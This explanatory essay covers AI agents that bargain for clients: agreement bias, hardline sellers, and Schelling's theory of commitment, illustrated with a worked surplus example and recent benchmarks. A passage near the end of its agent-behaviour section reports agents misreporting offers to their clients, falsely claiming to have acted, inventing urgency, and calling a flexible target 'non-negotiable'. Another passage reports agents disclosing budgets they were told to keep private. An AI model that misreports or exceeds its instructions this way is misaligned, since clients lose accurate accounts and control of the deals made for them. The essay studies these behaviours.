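# Agreement-seeking AI agents facing hardliners, walk-away threats and exploding offers

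## The bargaining situation and what it means to want a deal

Two parties bargain when both would gain from a deal but each would like different terms, as when a house is sold or a union and a firm negotiate wages. Some people now have an AI agent bargain for them. The agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that reads the other side's messages, makes offers and can close a deal for its principal, the person or organisation it serves. Such agents already trade real goods. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had agents bargain for 69 of its employees in December 2025. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in all, without asking their principals for approval before closing.

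Those buyers and sellers were colleagues, and the sums were small. A firm that buys from strangers through an agent will meet some who refuse to move on price, threaten to leave or give the agent only an hour to decide. If the agent's training or instructions push it to reach a deal, these sellers may be able to take most of the deal's value.

### A surplus of 40

A seller will accept no less than 60 for her goods. An AI agent is buying them for a client who values them at 100. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both sides better off than no sale. The difference of 40 is the surplus, the total gain from a deal. The price only determines how the two sides divide it. At 80, the seller and the client gain 20 each, which is an even split. At 95, the seller gains 35 and the client gains 5.

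In an example from the economist Abhinay Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000), an owner would sell her house for as little as £50,000 and a buyer would pay up to £70,000. Muthoo thought it "quite likely" that they would settle at £60,000 if they were equally impatient, but they could settle at any price in between. The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains that at every price inside such a range, at least one party would have conceded more to save the deal, and the other party knows it. "There is no resting place", Schelling wrote, so the outcome depends on tactics.

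A party's walk-away point is the worst terms it should accept, which in the worked example are 60 for the seller and 100 for the client. The walk-away point depends on the party's outside option, meaning what it would get from its best alternative to this deal. The example assumes that neither side has an alternative, so leaving is worth nothing to either. If a second supplier offered the client the same goods for 90, leaving would be worth 10 to him, his walk-away point would fall to 90, and the surplus would fall from 40 to 30. A price of 95, which would have gained him 5 before, would then leave him 5 worse off than buying elsewhere.

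An ultimatum is an offer that the other side can only accept or refuse, not counter. If the seller demands 95 as an ultimatum and the agent refuses, the talks end in an impasse, meaning they fail to reach a deal that would have benefited both, and a surplus of 40 is lost. Researchers often use "impasse" more loosely, for any negotiation that ends without a deal, including those that should. In the real-estate exercise that Taya Cohen, Geoffrey Leonardelli and Leigh Thompson used for *Avoiding the Agreement Trap*, the buyer's and seller's interests were incompatible, so the best thing for both was to walk away, losing only the time they had spent.

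### Taking anything better than nothing

People who call an agent "deal-seeking" may mean that it accepts any deal that is better than no deal, that it values reaching a deal for its own sake, or that others can count on it to concede. These properties cause different harms, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The textbook rational choice in a single encounter is to accept any deal better than none. The client's gain is 100 minus the price, and his gain from no deal is zero. An agent facing an ultimatum at 95 therefore accepts, because a gain of 5 is better than nothing, and it would also accept at 99. Schelling wrote that a side facing a truly final offer is free to refuse it but "chooses to take it".

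So a seller who fixes her price at 95 beats even an agent with no bias toward agreement. The agent makes no mistake by accepting, provided the seller really will not move and nothing else depends on the decision. A seller who only claims that she won't move may be bluffing, and Schelling argued that to be believed she has to bind herself in a way the other side can see. An agent that will meet the same seller again, or other sellers who hear what it paid, has more at stake than the 5.

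Unlike the textbook agent, many people will turn down a lopsided split and go home with nothing, a pattern researchers have reported since a 1982 ultimatum experiment by Werner Güth and colleagues. A negotiator who expects this makes more generous offers. The program in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026), built to play economic games in conversation, never offers a human opponent less than 37% of the sum on the table, because the offer might be rejected. Against an opponent it knows to be another AI agent, it will go down to 26%. Applied to the surplus of 40, those floors would let a seller ask about 85 from a human buyer and nearly 90 from an AI one. The floors are settings for one game and do not measure how often either kind of buyer refuses, but they do show that the designer took the difference between human and AI opponents into account.

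### Putting a value on agreement itself

An agent may also act as if closing a deal were worth something beyond what the deal brings its principal. This extra value is the agreement bonus. An agent with no bonus accepts any price below 100, which is what the purchase is worth to its client. An agent with a bonus of 8 adds 8 to the value of any deal, so it accepts any price below 108. At that limit, the client loses 8 and the seller gains 48, which is the whole surplus of 40 plus the client's loss.

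The same loss is harder to notice when there is an outside option. In the example with the second supplier at 90, the agent should now pay no more than 90, but the bonus leads it to pay 98. The purchase looks like a modest success because the goods are worth 100 to the client, yet he is 8 worse off than if the agent had bought from the second supplier.

People behave as though they had a bonus of this kind. Ece Tuncel, Alexandra Mislin, Selin Kesebir and Robin Pinkley tested for it in *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion* (2016). In one experiment, 561 people online chose between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous stranger, such as $35 for themselves and $40 for the stranger, or $40 for themselves and $36 for the stranger. The second option paid the chooser more and had a higher total. About 15% of choices went to the worse option when the two were labelled A and B, and about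 30% when the worse one was labelled "Agreement" and the better one "Impasse", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Getting to Yes Is Easier Than Saying No*.

Only the wording changed, so it accounts for the extra 15 points. The first 15% presumably reflects generosity or inattention rather than an agreement bonus. Most participants still took the money, and the sacrifice in that example was $5, so the result shows that the pull exists, not that it is large. In a face-to-face negotiation in the same paper, which is closer to real bargaining, "a substantial proportion" of people agreed to terms worse than their best alternative. Jennifer Warren, who wrote up the research for Pinkley's university in SMU's *Deal or No Deal* (2015), gave its implication as "agreement is itself a source of utility and impasse a source of disutility". Tuncel and colleagues found that the aversion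 to impasse was the stronger of the two, and a counterparty that threatens to leave exploits that aversion.

A negotiator who accepts a bad deal may not have a bonus for agreement; he may simply have misjudged his walk-away point. *The agreement bias in negotiation* (2010), an earlier version of research by Cohen and her co-authors, gives two explanations for bad deals, faulty judgement and a concern with being liked. Adding one teammate made negotiators better at walking away from a sale they should have rejected, and it helped most in the role with the most information to process, which points to faulty judgement. Tuncel's experiment removed that explanation by showing the amounts on screen. The distinction matters for an AI agent because stating the client's limit more clearly could correct a misjudgement without removing a bonus.

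The bonus also hurts the client when the available deals are profitable. Suppose the seller offers 95 and the agent can either accept or hold out for 80, with the talks collapsing if holding out fails. The client's choice is between a sure 5 and a chance of 20, so the agent should hold out whenever that chance is better than 25%. An agent with a bonus of 8 compares a sure 13 with a chance of 28, so it holds out only when the chance is better than 46%. If the chance is 40%, the agent settles for 5 even though holding out is worth 8 to the client on average. The larger the bonus, the more likely success must be before the agent will hold out.

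This makes the agent hasty. A hard cap of 100 on what the agent may pay would stop every purchase between 100 and 108, but it would not stop the agent from accepting 95 too early, because 95 is under the cap. Determining whether language models have an agreement bonus, and how they might have acquired it, requires evidence about their training and behaviour.

### When the other side knows

An agent's readiness to settle costs its client most when the counterparty knows about it. A seller who doesn't know that the agent would pay 108 may open at 90 and gladly accept 85, while one who knows will ask for 107 and wait. In Muthoo's example of a house sale, an owner who is in no hurry and knows that the buyer is desperate to move in sells for £69,000 and gets £19,000 of the £20,000 surplus. Schelling saw the same problem in American diplomacy. An executive branch free to negotiate the best arrangement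 it can may be unable to hold any position, because its partners "know, or believe obstinately" that the United States would rather concede than end the talks.

The words "believe obstinately" matter because the seller's belief affects her demand whether or not it is true. If she wrongly thinks that the agent has a bonus, she will hold out for 107, the agent will refuse, and they will reach an impasse over goods that they could have traded at 80. A reputation for eagerness can therefore hurt an agent with no bonus, though through missed deals instead of bad ones.

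*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which measures how well AI agents bargain for individual users, tests for this danger with a simulated counterparty that reacts to what an agent reveals. If the agent reveals its walk-away point, the counterparty offers exactly that and refuses to move. In the worked example, the price would be 100 and the client would gain nothing. If the agent reveals a deadline, a lack of alternatives or eagerness, the counterparty gives up at most half of the surplus, so the seller would never go below 80.

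Its designers meant this to be harsher than present practice, and they note that today's language models often fail to exploit a walk-away point even when they know it. One sale in Anthropic's experiment supports the second point. An employee named Rowan had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and when it advertised for a bicycle, it said it had up to $100 to spend and pleaded for help. The seller's agent asked $75 for an old folding bike and accepted $65. In another run, with a smaller Claude model selling, the same buyer got the same bike for $38. A tougher seller would have started at $100. Anthropic says it did not make the marketplace especially competitive or adversarial, so the low prices are weak evidence of what a determined hardliner could have extracted.

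### What a hard line has to achieve

A hardliner is a party that makes a demand and refuses to move from it, sincerely or as a tactic. An AI agent can close nearly every deal and still do badly, so counting closed deals will not show whether hardliners profit from AI agents. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models bargain over a price against simulated counterparts, with 1,800 negotiations for each model. They recorded separately how often a model closed a deal that was worth closing, what share of the surplus it won, and how often it agreed when no price could suit both sides.

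The model that closed the most deals, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, reached agreement in 99.9% of the viable cases and won 52% of the surplus. Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and won 69%. A simple script that gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer also closed 99.9%, but won only 39%. On a surplus of 40, those shares come to about 21, 28 and 15. Almost no model agreed to a deal when there was no viable price, which is reassuring about purchases at 108 but doesn't measure haste. These counterparts generally gave ground as the rounds went by, unlike a true hardliner.

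Zhang and colleagues also write a negotiator's expected gain as the chance of a deal multiplied by the gain from that deal, and the same formula applies to the other party. Assume that the seller could be certain of getting the even split, which gains her 20. A demand of 95 gains her 35 if the agent accepts and nothing if it refuses, so on average it beats the even split only if the agent accepts more than 57% of the time. A demand of 85 would gain her 25, so the agent would have to accept more than 80% of the time. The more she asks for, the less often she needs the agent to accept, but she should also expect it to accept less often.

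An agent that accepts any deal better than none will take 95 every time, so the seller gains from a hard line at no risk. The hard line becomes a gamble if the agent sometimes refuses or the client has another supplier. Under what conditions does a hardline seller end up with more than the 20 it would get from an even split, and how often does a hard line end in no deal?

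## Why AI agents may lean toward agreement

Taking a hard line against an agent is worthwhile only if the agent accepts often enough, and an agent with an agreement bonus will accept more often than one without. Developers could give a model such a bonus by accident, by training it to please people or by rewarding it for closed deals. A client could do the same with instructions that stress the risk of getting nothing. Researchers have measured in some detail how language models bargain, but the measurements provide much less evidence about where a model's habits came from.

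### Training to please

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it on examples of helpful conversation and on people's ratings of its replies. Assistants tend to side with a user's beliefs over the truth, according to earlier research cited in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). In that research the assistant agreed with the person it served. An agent buying for a client might carry the habit over to the seller, because her messages reach the model as text to answer, much as the client's do. To test this, researchers would have to let the same model bargain before and after it is trained as an assistant.

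Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, suggested a similar cause for what they saw in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has private values, between $0.10 and $1.00, for the other colours. On each of nine turns, one player offers chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two decide whether to accept. The researchers had 216 people play for real money, then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o agents and groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, both models from 2024. They also tested groups of statistical agents, which estimated the other players' values from their past decisions and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain.

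With three colours, the GPT-4o groups achieved 62% of the largest possible surplus and the human groups 59%, but their offers were very different. People mostly offered about one chip for each chip they wanted. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have left the proposer worse off. Other language models accepted most of these offers.

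The language models' lean toward agreement was in what they offered. That high acceptance rate is weak evidence of eagerness, because anyone would accept five chips for one. The statistical agents accepted every offer that gained them anything, so they were at least as willing to accept. Many proposals in their groups failed because the proposer asked for too much, but those groups still captured the most surplus, 74% to 80% across the versions of the game.

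By settling early, the models also missed later trades. In one example, a player valued red chips at $0.10 and blue ones at $0.30. The player swapped nine red for nine blue and gained $1.80. On the next turn, someone offered ten blue for ten red, which would have gained the player $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left. GPT-4o agents often committed their chips too soon in this way.

Qian and colleagues call the causes opaque. They suggest that training on cooperative dialogue rewards a model for avoiding friction, that models respond passively when they get no feedback on their performance during the task, and that models have learned to avoid lopsided outcomes. They compared finished models, so their experiment can't separate these explanations. They also never put a language model against a statistical agent, so the warning that tougher opponents could exploit such generosity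 is a prediction.

Newer models lose money because of how the other side words its messages. In TERMS-Bench, the simulated counterparts set their prices by formula, and a language model only turns each decision into a message. Some counterparts send messages that reveal their mood and intentions, while matched counterparts reveal little. The extra information ought to help, yet Zhang and colleagues found that all 13 models won a smaller share of the surplus from the more expressive counterparts. The difference ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, or between 0.4 and 2.5 on a surplus of 40. The researchers think agents concede too much to warm messages and react badly to pressure. When they repeated the test with real Amazon products and prices, the loss shrank for all 11 models they tried, so a public reference price seems to offer some protection.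 We would expect a model trained to please to concede to a friendly seller, but a model that misread the messages would lose money too.

### Rewards for closed deals

If a developer trains an agent on a score equal to the client's gain plus 8 points for any closed deal, the training produces an agreement bonus of exactly 8. A score that counted only closed deals would be worse, because the agent would learn to accept any price.

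Whether developers have trained agents this way is a separate question. Zhang and colleagues complain that tests of negotiating agents usually reduce performance to outcomes such as the deal rate, but a test affects a model only if the developer trains on it or uses it to choose between versions. Their experiment evaluated finished models. It shows what the deal rate fails to measure, but not whether the use of deal rates has made any model more eager to agree.

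An agent trained on a fairer score can also learn the wrong lesson if every practice negotiation has room for a deal. In one of the haggling games that Pan and colleagues used, the goods cost the seller 40 and are worth 90 to the buyer, and both get nothing if they fail to agree, so walking away is never the best outcome. An agent trained only on games like this would have no chance to learn when to walk away.

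In 600 of each model's 1,800 negotiations in TERMS-Bench, no price suits both sides. The program sets the buyer's limit below the seller's by a chosen gap, centred on a chosen midpoint. With a midpoint of 80 and a gap of 10, the buyer can pay at most 75 and the seller needs at least 85. Small gaps are the hardest to recognise, because the talks look like ones with just a little room for a deal. The simulated counterpart never goes past its own limit, so a deal can only happen if the agent breaks its client's limit. Twelve of the 13 models never did this, and Qwen3.6-Plus did it once.

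These agents were given their limit in writing. In a commercial version of the test, the agent plays a merchant who has to work out whether a price is profitable from the resale value, the costs and the size of the order. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, walked away from 66% of these negotiations, but it refused the wrong deals and still lost money on about a third of the deals it closed.

When a deal is possible, the deal rate doesn't show how much the agent conceded to get it. GLM-5.1 closed 95.1% of the viable negotiations, a lower rate than every other model except GPT-4o-mini, but it won 72% of the surplus when it did close, the highest share. On a surplus of 40, counting failed talks as zero, GLM-5.1 would gain its client about 27 per negotiation, against about 21 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which closed the most deals. A firm that chose its agent by deal rate would pick Doubao and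 gain over 6 less per negotiation.

Doubao compromised quickly when a deal was possible and held firm at its limit when none was, as an agent with a moderate bonus for reaching a deal would. It may instead have been poor at judging how much further the counterpart would move. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of such uncertainty by telling agents the counterpart's hidden limit, urgency and stance. With this information, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 matched a program designed to play optimally against the same counterparts, so they had fallen short mainly because they lacked it. This doesn't rule out a bonus, because an agent that knows the seller's limit has much less reason to fear losing the deal.

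### Instructions from the client

A client can make an agent too willing to settle just by telling it how much it may spend. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, haggle over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, while the buyer's agent knew the list price and its budget and was told to get the lowest price it could. The five budgets ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the list price.

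Agents with bigger budgets got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest average discounts. Agents that could afford the list price tended to accept the seller's offer as soon as it came within budget, which the researchers call early settlement. Some of the gap may arise because a buyer who can't afford the list price can only close at a discount. That can't explain why, at the largest budget, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen2.5 models sometimes paid more than the list price. Often, the seller had asked about the budget and the buyer's agent had revealed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary. The seller then raised its price to match.

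DeepSeek's models and the newer OpenAI models in the test (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3) did not overpay, and all nine models tested are now old. The weaker models confused a limit with a goal, and that distinction still matters to anyone who writes instructions. In the worked example, "you may spend up to 100" sets the worst acceptable outcome, and an agent that treats it as the goal will settle for 95.

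Pan and colleagues examined what happens when the client stays involved. Each of eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, played seven bargaining games against a copy of itself. In half of the 11,200 runs, both agents had only written instructions. In the other half, one agent also had a client, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who could give guidance at the start, answer questions during the talks and approve or reject the final deal.

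Some of these clients did push for a settlement. In one game, where two campers divide food, water and firewood, the client told the agent to "seek a mutually beneficial agreement rather than no deal" and approved the other camper's first counter-offer. The deal gave the client 21 points and the other camper 16, against 5 each for no deal. Another round could have helped both. The client valued food above water and the other camper valued water above food, so each would have gained a point if the client had traded one package of water for one of food.

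In a game about dividing books, hats and balls, an agent told its client that the other side had offered both hats and the ball, when the offer did not include the ball. The client ordered the agent to accept at once and "not prolong negotiations merely to test for marginal gains". The client discovered the error only at the approval step and refused the deal.

On average, though, having a client made agents tougher. The side with a client earned 13.7% more, conceded in smaller steps and made 5.0 offers per negotiation, compared with 2.9 when neither side had a client. The earnings gain was largest in simple contests over one sum of money. It disappeared in the camping game and the game with books and hats, which also reward finding good trades. In the camping game, agents with a client conceded in larger steps than agents without one. A client who fears having no deal can push an agent to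 settle faster, but most of the simulated clients didn't. Real people may be more nervous. In Tuncel and colleagues' experiment, some gave up money just to avoid an option labelled "Impasse".

The comparison also shows how agents behave without supervision. A client who answered every question with "I'll leave it to you" brought no gain (−0.3%), and one who gave guidance only at the start brought a gain of 7.0%. When two sides divide a fixed sum, one gains only what the other loses, unless they also close more deals. Much of the gain in the price games therefore probably came from an identical model on the other side, which had only its written instructions and gave way to firmer bargaining.

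Agents sometimes pressed their own clients to settle. In one run, an agent urged its client to accept by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. The researchers found that in 14.3% of runs with a client, agents misreported to the client, falsely claimed to have acted, or invented urgency. The rate was 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Not all of these errors favoured a deal, and they had no measurable effect on earnings. But a client who relies on approving the final terms still depends on the agent's account of the alternatives, which may be wrong.

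### Agents that hold out

Some models are reluctant to agree. Zhang and colleagues sorted 13 models into five bargaining styles, from "accepter" to "refuser", including one group that opens with a strong demand and holds it. A model's style varied little with the kind of counterpart, and no model switched styles. A model that holds out against everyone will do well against a seller who is bluffing, but it will lose deals with one who really can't go lower. GPT-4o-mini closed only 52% of the viable negotiations, and still won just 36% of the surplus when it did close.

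In the consumer-market simulations, o3 was the strongest bargainer overall, winning large discounts as a buyer and conceding little as a seller. However, its deal rate as a seller was below average at every budget level. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but closed too few sales to earn a high total profit. The models that closed the most sales, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Qwen, earned thin margins. Some of these older models gave too much away to get a deal, while others lost too many deals by asking for too much.

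Zhu and colleagues also found that some buyers' agents neither accepted a seller's final price nor left, but kept asking for less until the talks reached the 30-round limit. This happened most with weak models on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. The lack of a deal does not show that these agents were tough, since a tough buyer who could not afford the price would say so and go elsewhere. An agent that keeps talking when there is nothing left to win may have the same trouble ending a negotiation as one that accepts a bad price.

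Newer models can sound tougher than their clients want. Pan and colleagues found that agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 2.9% of runs without a client and 17.4% of runs with one. One client had called its target "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". The tactic made little difference to earnings. An agent that does this may look like a hardliner to the seller, which makes an impasse more likely if she is one too.

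### How far the label fits current models

Most recent models are "agreement-seeking" in the sense that they close nearly every deal worth closing, but the models in TERMS-Bench almost never paid more than their client's stated limit. They also gave away less than the term suggests. Every model in that test except GPT-4o-mini won more than half of the surplus, so in the worked example they would have bought at less than 80. The counterparts in that test made concessions, and a seller who never does could do much better against the same models.

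The models differ a great deal in how much they show the haste that a hardliner would exploit. Doubao's results suggest an agent in a hurry, while GLM-5.1's do not. A few sentences of guidance from a client made most of the models bargain harder, so some of their softness probably comes from their instructions, which a client can change. Claude Sonnet 5 is an exception, as its earnings rose by only 1.7% with a client, too little to distinguish from chance.

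Researchers could measure the bonus by telling the agent its odds. Suppose the seller offers 95, and the agent knows the exact chance that holding out will bring the price down to 80 instead of ending the talks. A bonus would raise the chance the agent needs before it holds out. Ordinary caution would raise it too, so the researchers would also need to offer the agent the same choice as a plain gamble, between a sure gain of 5 and a chance at 20, with no seller and no deal. If the agent demanded better odds in the negotiation than in the gamble, the difference would measure the value it puts on agreement.

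## How a binding refusal to move wins most of the surplus

A seller who asks 95 but would take 60 can lower her price, so the agent has reason to wait until she does. Suppose she first makes an enforceable bet with a third party that costs her 40 if she sells for less than 95. If she then sold at 80, she would gain 20 on the goods and lose 40 on the bet. Any price below 95 now leaves her worse off than no sale, and she can prove it by showing the agent the bet. The agent has to pay 95 or go without a deal, so it pays. Its client, who values the goods at 100, gains 5, while the seller gains 35 and owes nothing on the bet.

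In Schelling's example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes a bet that will cost him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. The owner can then sell at $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet is a commitment, a step that removes or penalises a party's own freedom to concede later. Keeping that freedom can be a disadvantage in bargaining, because it may only be "freedom to capitulate".

Schelling explained why this works with an idea from accident law, the "last clear chance", which belongs to the driver who could still have prevented a crash when the other no longer could. A committed seller leaves that chance with the agent. She can't come down to 80, so only the agent can save the deal, by paying 95.

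The penalty has to be large enough. With a bet of only 20, the seller would still gain from any price above 80. An agent that knew the terms could offer 81, and she would do better to accept, pay the 20 and keep 1 than to lose the sale. She would have been far better off with an even split and no bet. Because she will take any price above 60 plus the penalty, only a penalty of 35 or more rules out everything below 95. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), which includes the earlier essay, gives the general rule that the penalty must exceed what the party would gain by breaking its commitment, and that a smaller one is a loss to whoever takes it on.

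### What a commitment needs

The seller gets her 35 only if the commitment binds her, she makes it before the agent makes one of its own, and the agent learns of it and believes it. The price must also leave the client some gain, and there must be no easy way out of the commitment.

A contract binds the seller only as long as the other party won't cancel it. The third party in the seller's bet collects 40 only if she sells below 95, which she won't do while the bet stands, so he can expect nothing from it. The agent could offer him 2 to cancel it and tell him that it will otherwise buy at 95. If he agrees, the seller is free to take 80 again. Schelling saw this weakness and suggested betting with several people, since bringing all of them into the talks might cost too much. He also imagined firms that would hold such contracts as a business and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

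If the agent never hears about the bet, it may hold out for 80 because it believes she will lower her price. She can't, so the deal fails and each side loses the 20 it would have gained from an even split. Schelling called a commitment that the other side cannot see "a needless surrender of flexibility".

A commitment is credible only if the other side has evidence that it will hold, so telling the agent about it is not enough either. Schelling noted that you can post someone a signed cheque, but you can't prove over the telephone that a cheque's signature is real. An agent that receives only text can't verify a commitment for the same reason, because a bluffing seller can write "I cannot go below 95" just as a committed one can.

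Timing matters because the other side can use the same tactic. Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. There, if both sides know each other's limits, the first to make an offer with those words wins. If the agent binds itself to 65 first, the seller must choose between a gain of 5 and no gain. But if she has already bound herself to 95 without the agent knowing, the agent's commitment leaves no price both can accept, a danger that grows when both sides can commit.

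Committing to a price fails if the other side has a better alternative. Suppose the client can buy from the second supplier at 90 and the seller doesn't know it. She binds herself to 95, the agent buys elsewhere, and she gets nothing, although she and the client could have traded at any price between 60 and 90. Schelling listed this risk among the features common to his examples. A seller who is unsure of the client's alternatives should therefore commit to a lower price. If she thinks there is a one in four chance that he has the second supplier, she earns about 26 on average by committing to 95 and 29 by committing to 89, which the client will accept either way.

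The seller may also leave herself a way to concede without lowering her price. She can keep it at 95 and add free delivery that costs her 12 and is worth 12 to the client. He then gains 17 and she gains 23, as if the price had been 83. Schelling's example was a union that has sworn to win a certain wage and accepts fringe benefits instead. An agent that sees the seller can make such a concession will hold out for it, so her commitment is weaker from the start.

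The agent can even give the seller an excuse to concede. If she has promised never to discount a single item, the agent can point out that this is a bulk order. It should avoid treating her concession as a defeat, because she has a reason not to concede if she expects it to make her look weak in later talks.

### How people bind themselves

Few sellers can find someone to accept such a bet. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Most of the methods he described put something else at stake.

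A seller with other customers can stake her reputation on holding firm. Suppose two more buyers are coming, and each will pay 95 if she holds firm now but only 80 if she gives in. Selling to this client at 80 gains her 20 today but costs her 15 on each later sale, or 30 in all, so she will refuse 80 even without a bet. With only one more buyer, selling at 80 would gain her 20 and cost her only 15, so the agent could safely wait for her to give in.

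Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains what makes a stake like this credible. In his example, two players meet twice. A player who acts aggressively in the first meeting gains 20 immediately but loses 30 in the second, because the relationship turns hostile. The loss is credible because once each player expects the other to be aggressive, neither gains by being friendly alone. Similarly, the seller's reputation protects her position only if later buyers would change their offers after hearing that she gave in.

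They also have to hear about it. Schelling pointed out that a reputation is at stake only if both the original demand and the final terms are public. An agent can therefore weaken this commitment by offering to keep the price confidential. If the seller trusts the agent to do that, she can take 80 today and still ask the next buyer for 95.

Union leaders can bind themselves through their members. If a union wants $2 an hour and expects an offer of $1.60, its leaders may persuade the members that the company can afford $2 and that any negotiator who gets much less is incompetent. The leaders then cannot settle for less without losing control of the members or their posts, and the company can see this. Governments similarly bind themselves before international talks by making public statements that will make any concession look like appeasement.

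A commitment to a principle is easier to defend than a commitment to a number. Schelling asked why anyone would believe that a union was immovable at $2.07½ and not at $2.02¼. If the figure follows from a rule, such as matching the cost of living, the union can't give way on the figure without giving up the rule. In the worked example, with a list price of 100, "we never discount by more than 5%" is a stronger position than "we won't go below 95".

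Schelling supported all this with examples, though he conceded that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator is using such a tactic deliberately. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations in which he saw his ideas "evidenced continually in practice". *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that his reliance on microeconomics and an American Cold War outlook led him to misrepresent how the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam went. That criticism is about governments in crises, where it is hard to know what the other side wants or has understood. The house sale is much simpler, but a seller can also be wrong to assume that a buyer will read her commitment as she meant it.

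### When it helps to seem irrational

Schelling wrote that a man who knocks on your door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money "if his eyes are bloodshot". A calm man has no reason to carry out the threat, and you know it. Similarly, a seller who would be so offended by an offer of 80 that she would rather keep the goods needs no bet to make her refusal believable, provided the agent can tell this about her. A skilled negotiator who is not really stubborn may find it hard to look as stubborn as someone who is.

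Being unable to understand a binding commitment can also protect the agent facing one. If the agent will keep asking for 80 whatever the seller shows it, the seller gains nothing by binding herself to 95, and she won't do it if she knows this in advance.

Schelling treated rationality as a collection of separate abilities, such as hearing a message, controlling one's own money and having rational partners. A person can sometimes give these up. Someone facing extortion, for example, might escape it by having the courts freeze his assets. Schelling had also heard that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate a careless attitude to injury, which makes them harder to discipline and better able to coerce others. That report was secondhand, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

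Each of these disabilities helps only if the other side knows about it before acting. If the seller doesn't know that the agent cannot understand commitments, she won't be deterred from binding herself to 95, and if she does so, the agent will lose the client a gain of 5.

### Sending someone who cannot concede

A negotiator can also send a delegate who is less able or less willing to concede. Schelling described two ways this helps. The delegate may have instructions that are hard to change and that the other side can see, as when American negotiators work within limits set by a law that Congress will not meet in time to amend. Or the delegate may have different incentives. A motorist who threatens to sue over a damaged car may not mean it, but an insurance company has to carry out such threats to be taken seriously after the next accident.

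The seller could hire a dealer and give him sole authority to sell. He earns 3 if he sells at 95 or more, pays a fine of 1 if he sells for less, and gets nothing if there is no sale. He will therefore refuse 80, even though that price would suit the seller. The agent pays 95, and after the dealer's fee the seller gains 32, which is 12 more than from an even split. Schelling made the same point with a small game in which a player gains by handing the decision to someone else, even after funding that person's reward. The seller must not be able to dismiss the dealer during the talks, or the agent will wait for her to do so.

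Economists disagree about how much the other side must be able to see for delegation to work. Michael Katz argued in 1991 that a delegate whose contract is hidden cannot serve as a commitment. Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai showed in 1997 that even hidden delegation can affect the outcome of an ultimatum game under some conditions. In *Strategic Delegation* (2001), Fershtman and Gneezy tested delegation in an ultimatum game and found that proposers who used a delegate got a larger share. These proposers were not using the delegate to bind themselves, so commitment cannot explain the gain. Perhaps people resent a hard offer less when it reaches them through somebody else.

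Responders did worse when they used a delegate whom the proposer could not observe. Proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. A client who sends an AI agent is in much the same position as these responders, because the agent answers demands on his behalf and sellers will judge how easily it gives in.

A negotiator can also pretend to have a delegate. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) describes an ultimatum game in which proposers could let a third party decide the division, and could tell the responder they had done so whether or not it was true. A significant number of proposers decided the division themselves but claimed to have delegated it. An agent that hears "my manager won't approve less than 95" therefore learns very little unless it can check the claim.

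### A program as the seller's delegate

The seller could give the job to a program that cannot accept less than 95. A shop's checkout page already works this way, and shoppers don't haggle with it. The program costs little to run and doesn't get tired or make concessions to be liked. It could also offer the same terms to thousands of buyers, which would give the seller a reputation to protect.

The seller can still change the program's minimum price whenever she likes, so an agent that thinks she is watching has reason to wait. The commitment is stronger if she can't be reached until the talks end, or if other buyers would notice a lower price and ask for it too. The agent can't see the program's settings from its messages, so a published price list or a record of refusing other buyers would be better evidence than the program's own statement that it cannot go lower.

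A simple script is probably a better hardliner than a language model, because buyers know that language models can change their position during a conversation. The agents that Pan and colleagues tested sometimes presented flexible targets as fixed, and buyers who learn this will discount such claims, including the true ones. But a script cannot detect when it has asked for too much. If the buyer can pay at most 90, a script that asks for 95 loses the sale and keeps asking for 95.

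### A reasonable agent with full authority

The buying agent in the worked example has none of this protection. It can spend up to 100 and, like the agents in Anthropic's marketplace, can close without asking the client, so it cannot truthfully say that the client forbids a price above 80. Sellers also expect it to choose sensibly among its options. Schelling doubted the common advice to choose good negotiators and give them complete flexibility, because a negotiator's power often comes from "a manifest inability to make concessions". Limiting the agent's authority could give it some of that power, but has its own drawbacks.

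An agreement bonus makes things worse in a way that Schelling anticipated. In a footnote, he considered negotiators whose rewards depend more on reaching agreement than on the terms. Even poor terms are much better for them than no deal, so their main concern may be to stop the other side from committing itself to something they cannot accept. This gives them a reason to reveal their true limit early. An agent with a large bonus might tell the seller that it cannot go above 100, so that she doesn't bind herself to 110. That would protect the deal but invite her to ask for 100. Zhu and colleagues saw buyers' agents reveal their budgets in negotiations with sellers, although their experiment doesn't show that this was the reason.

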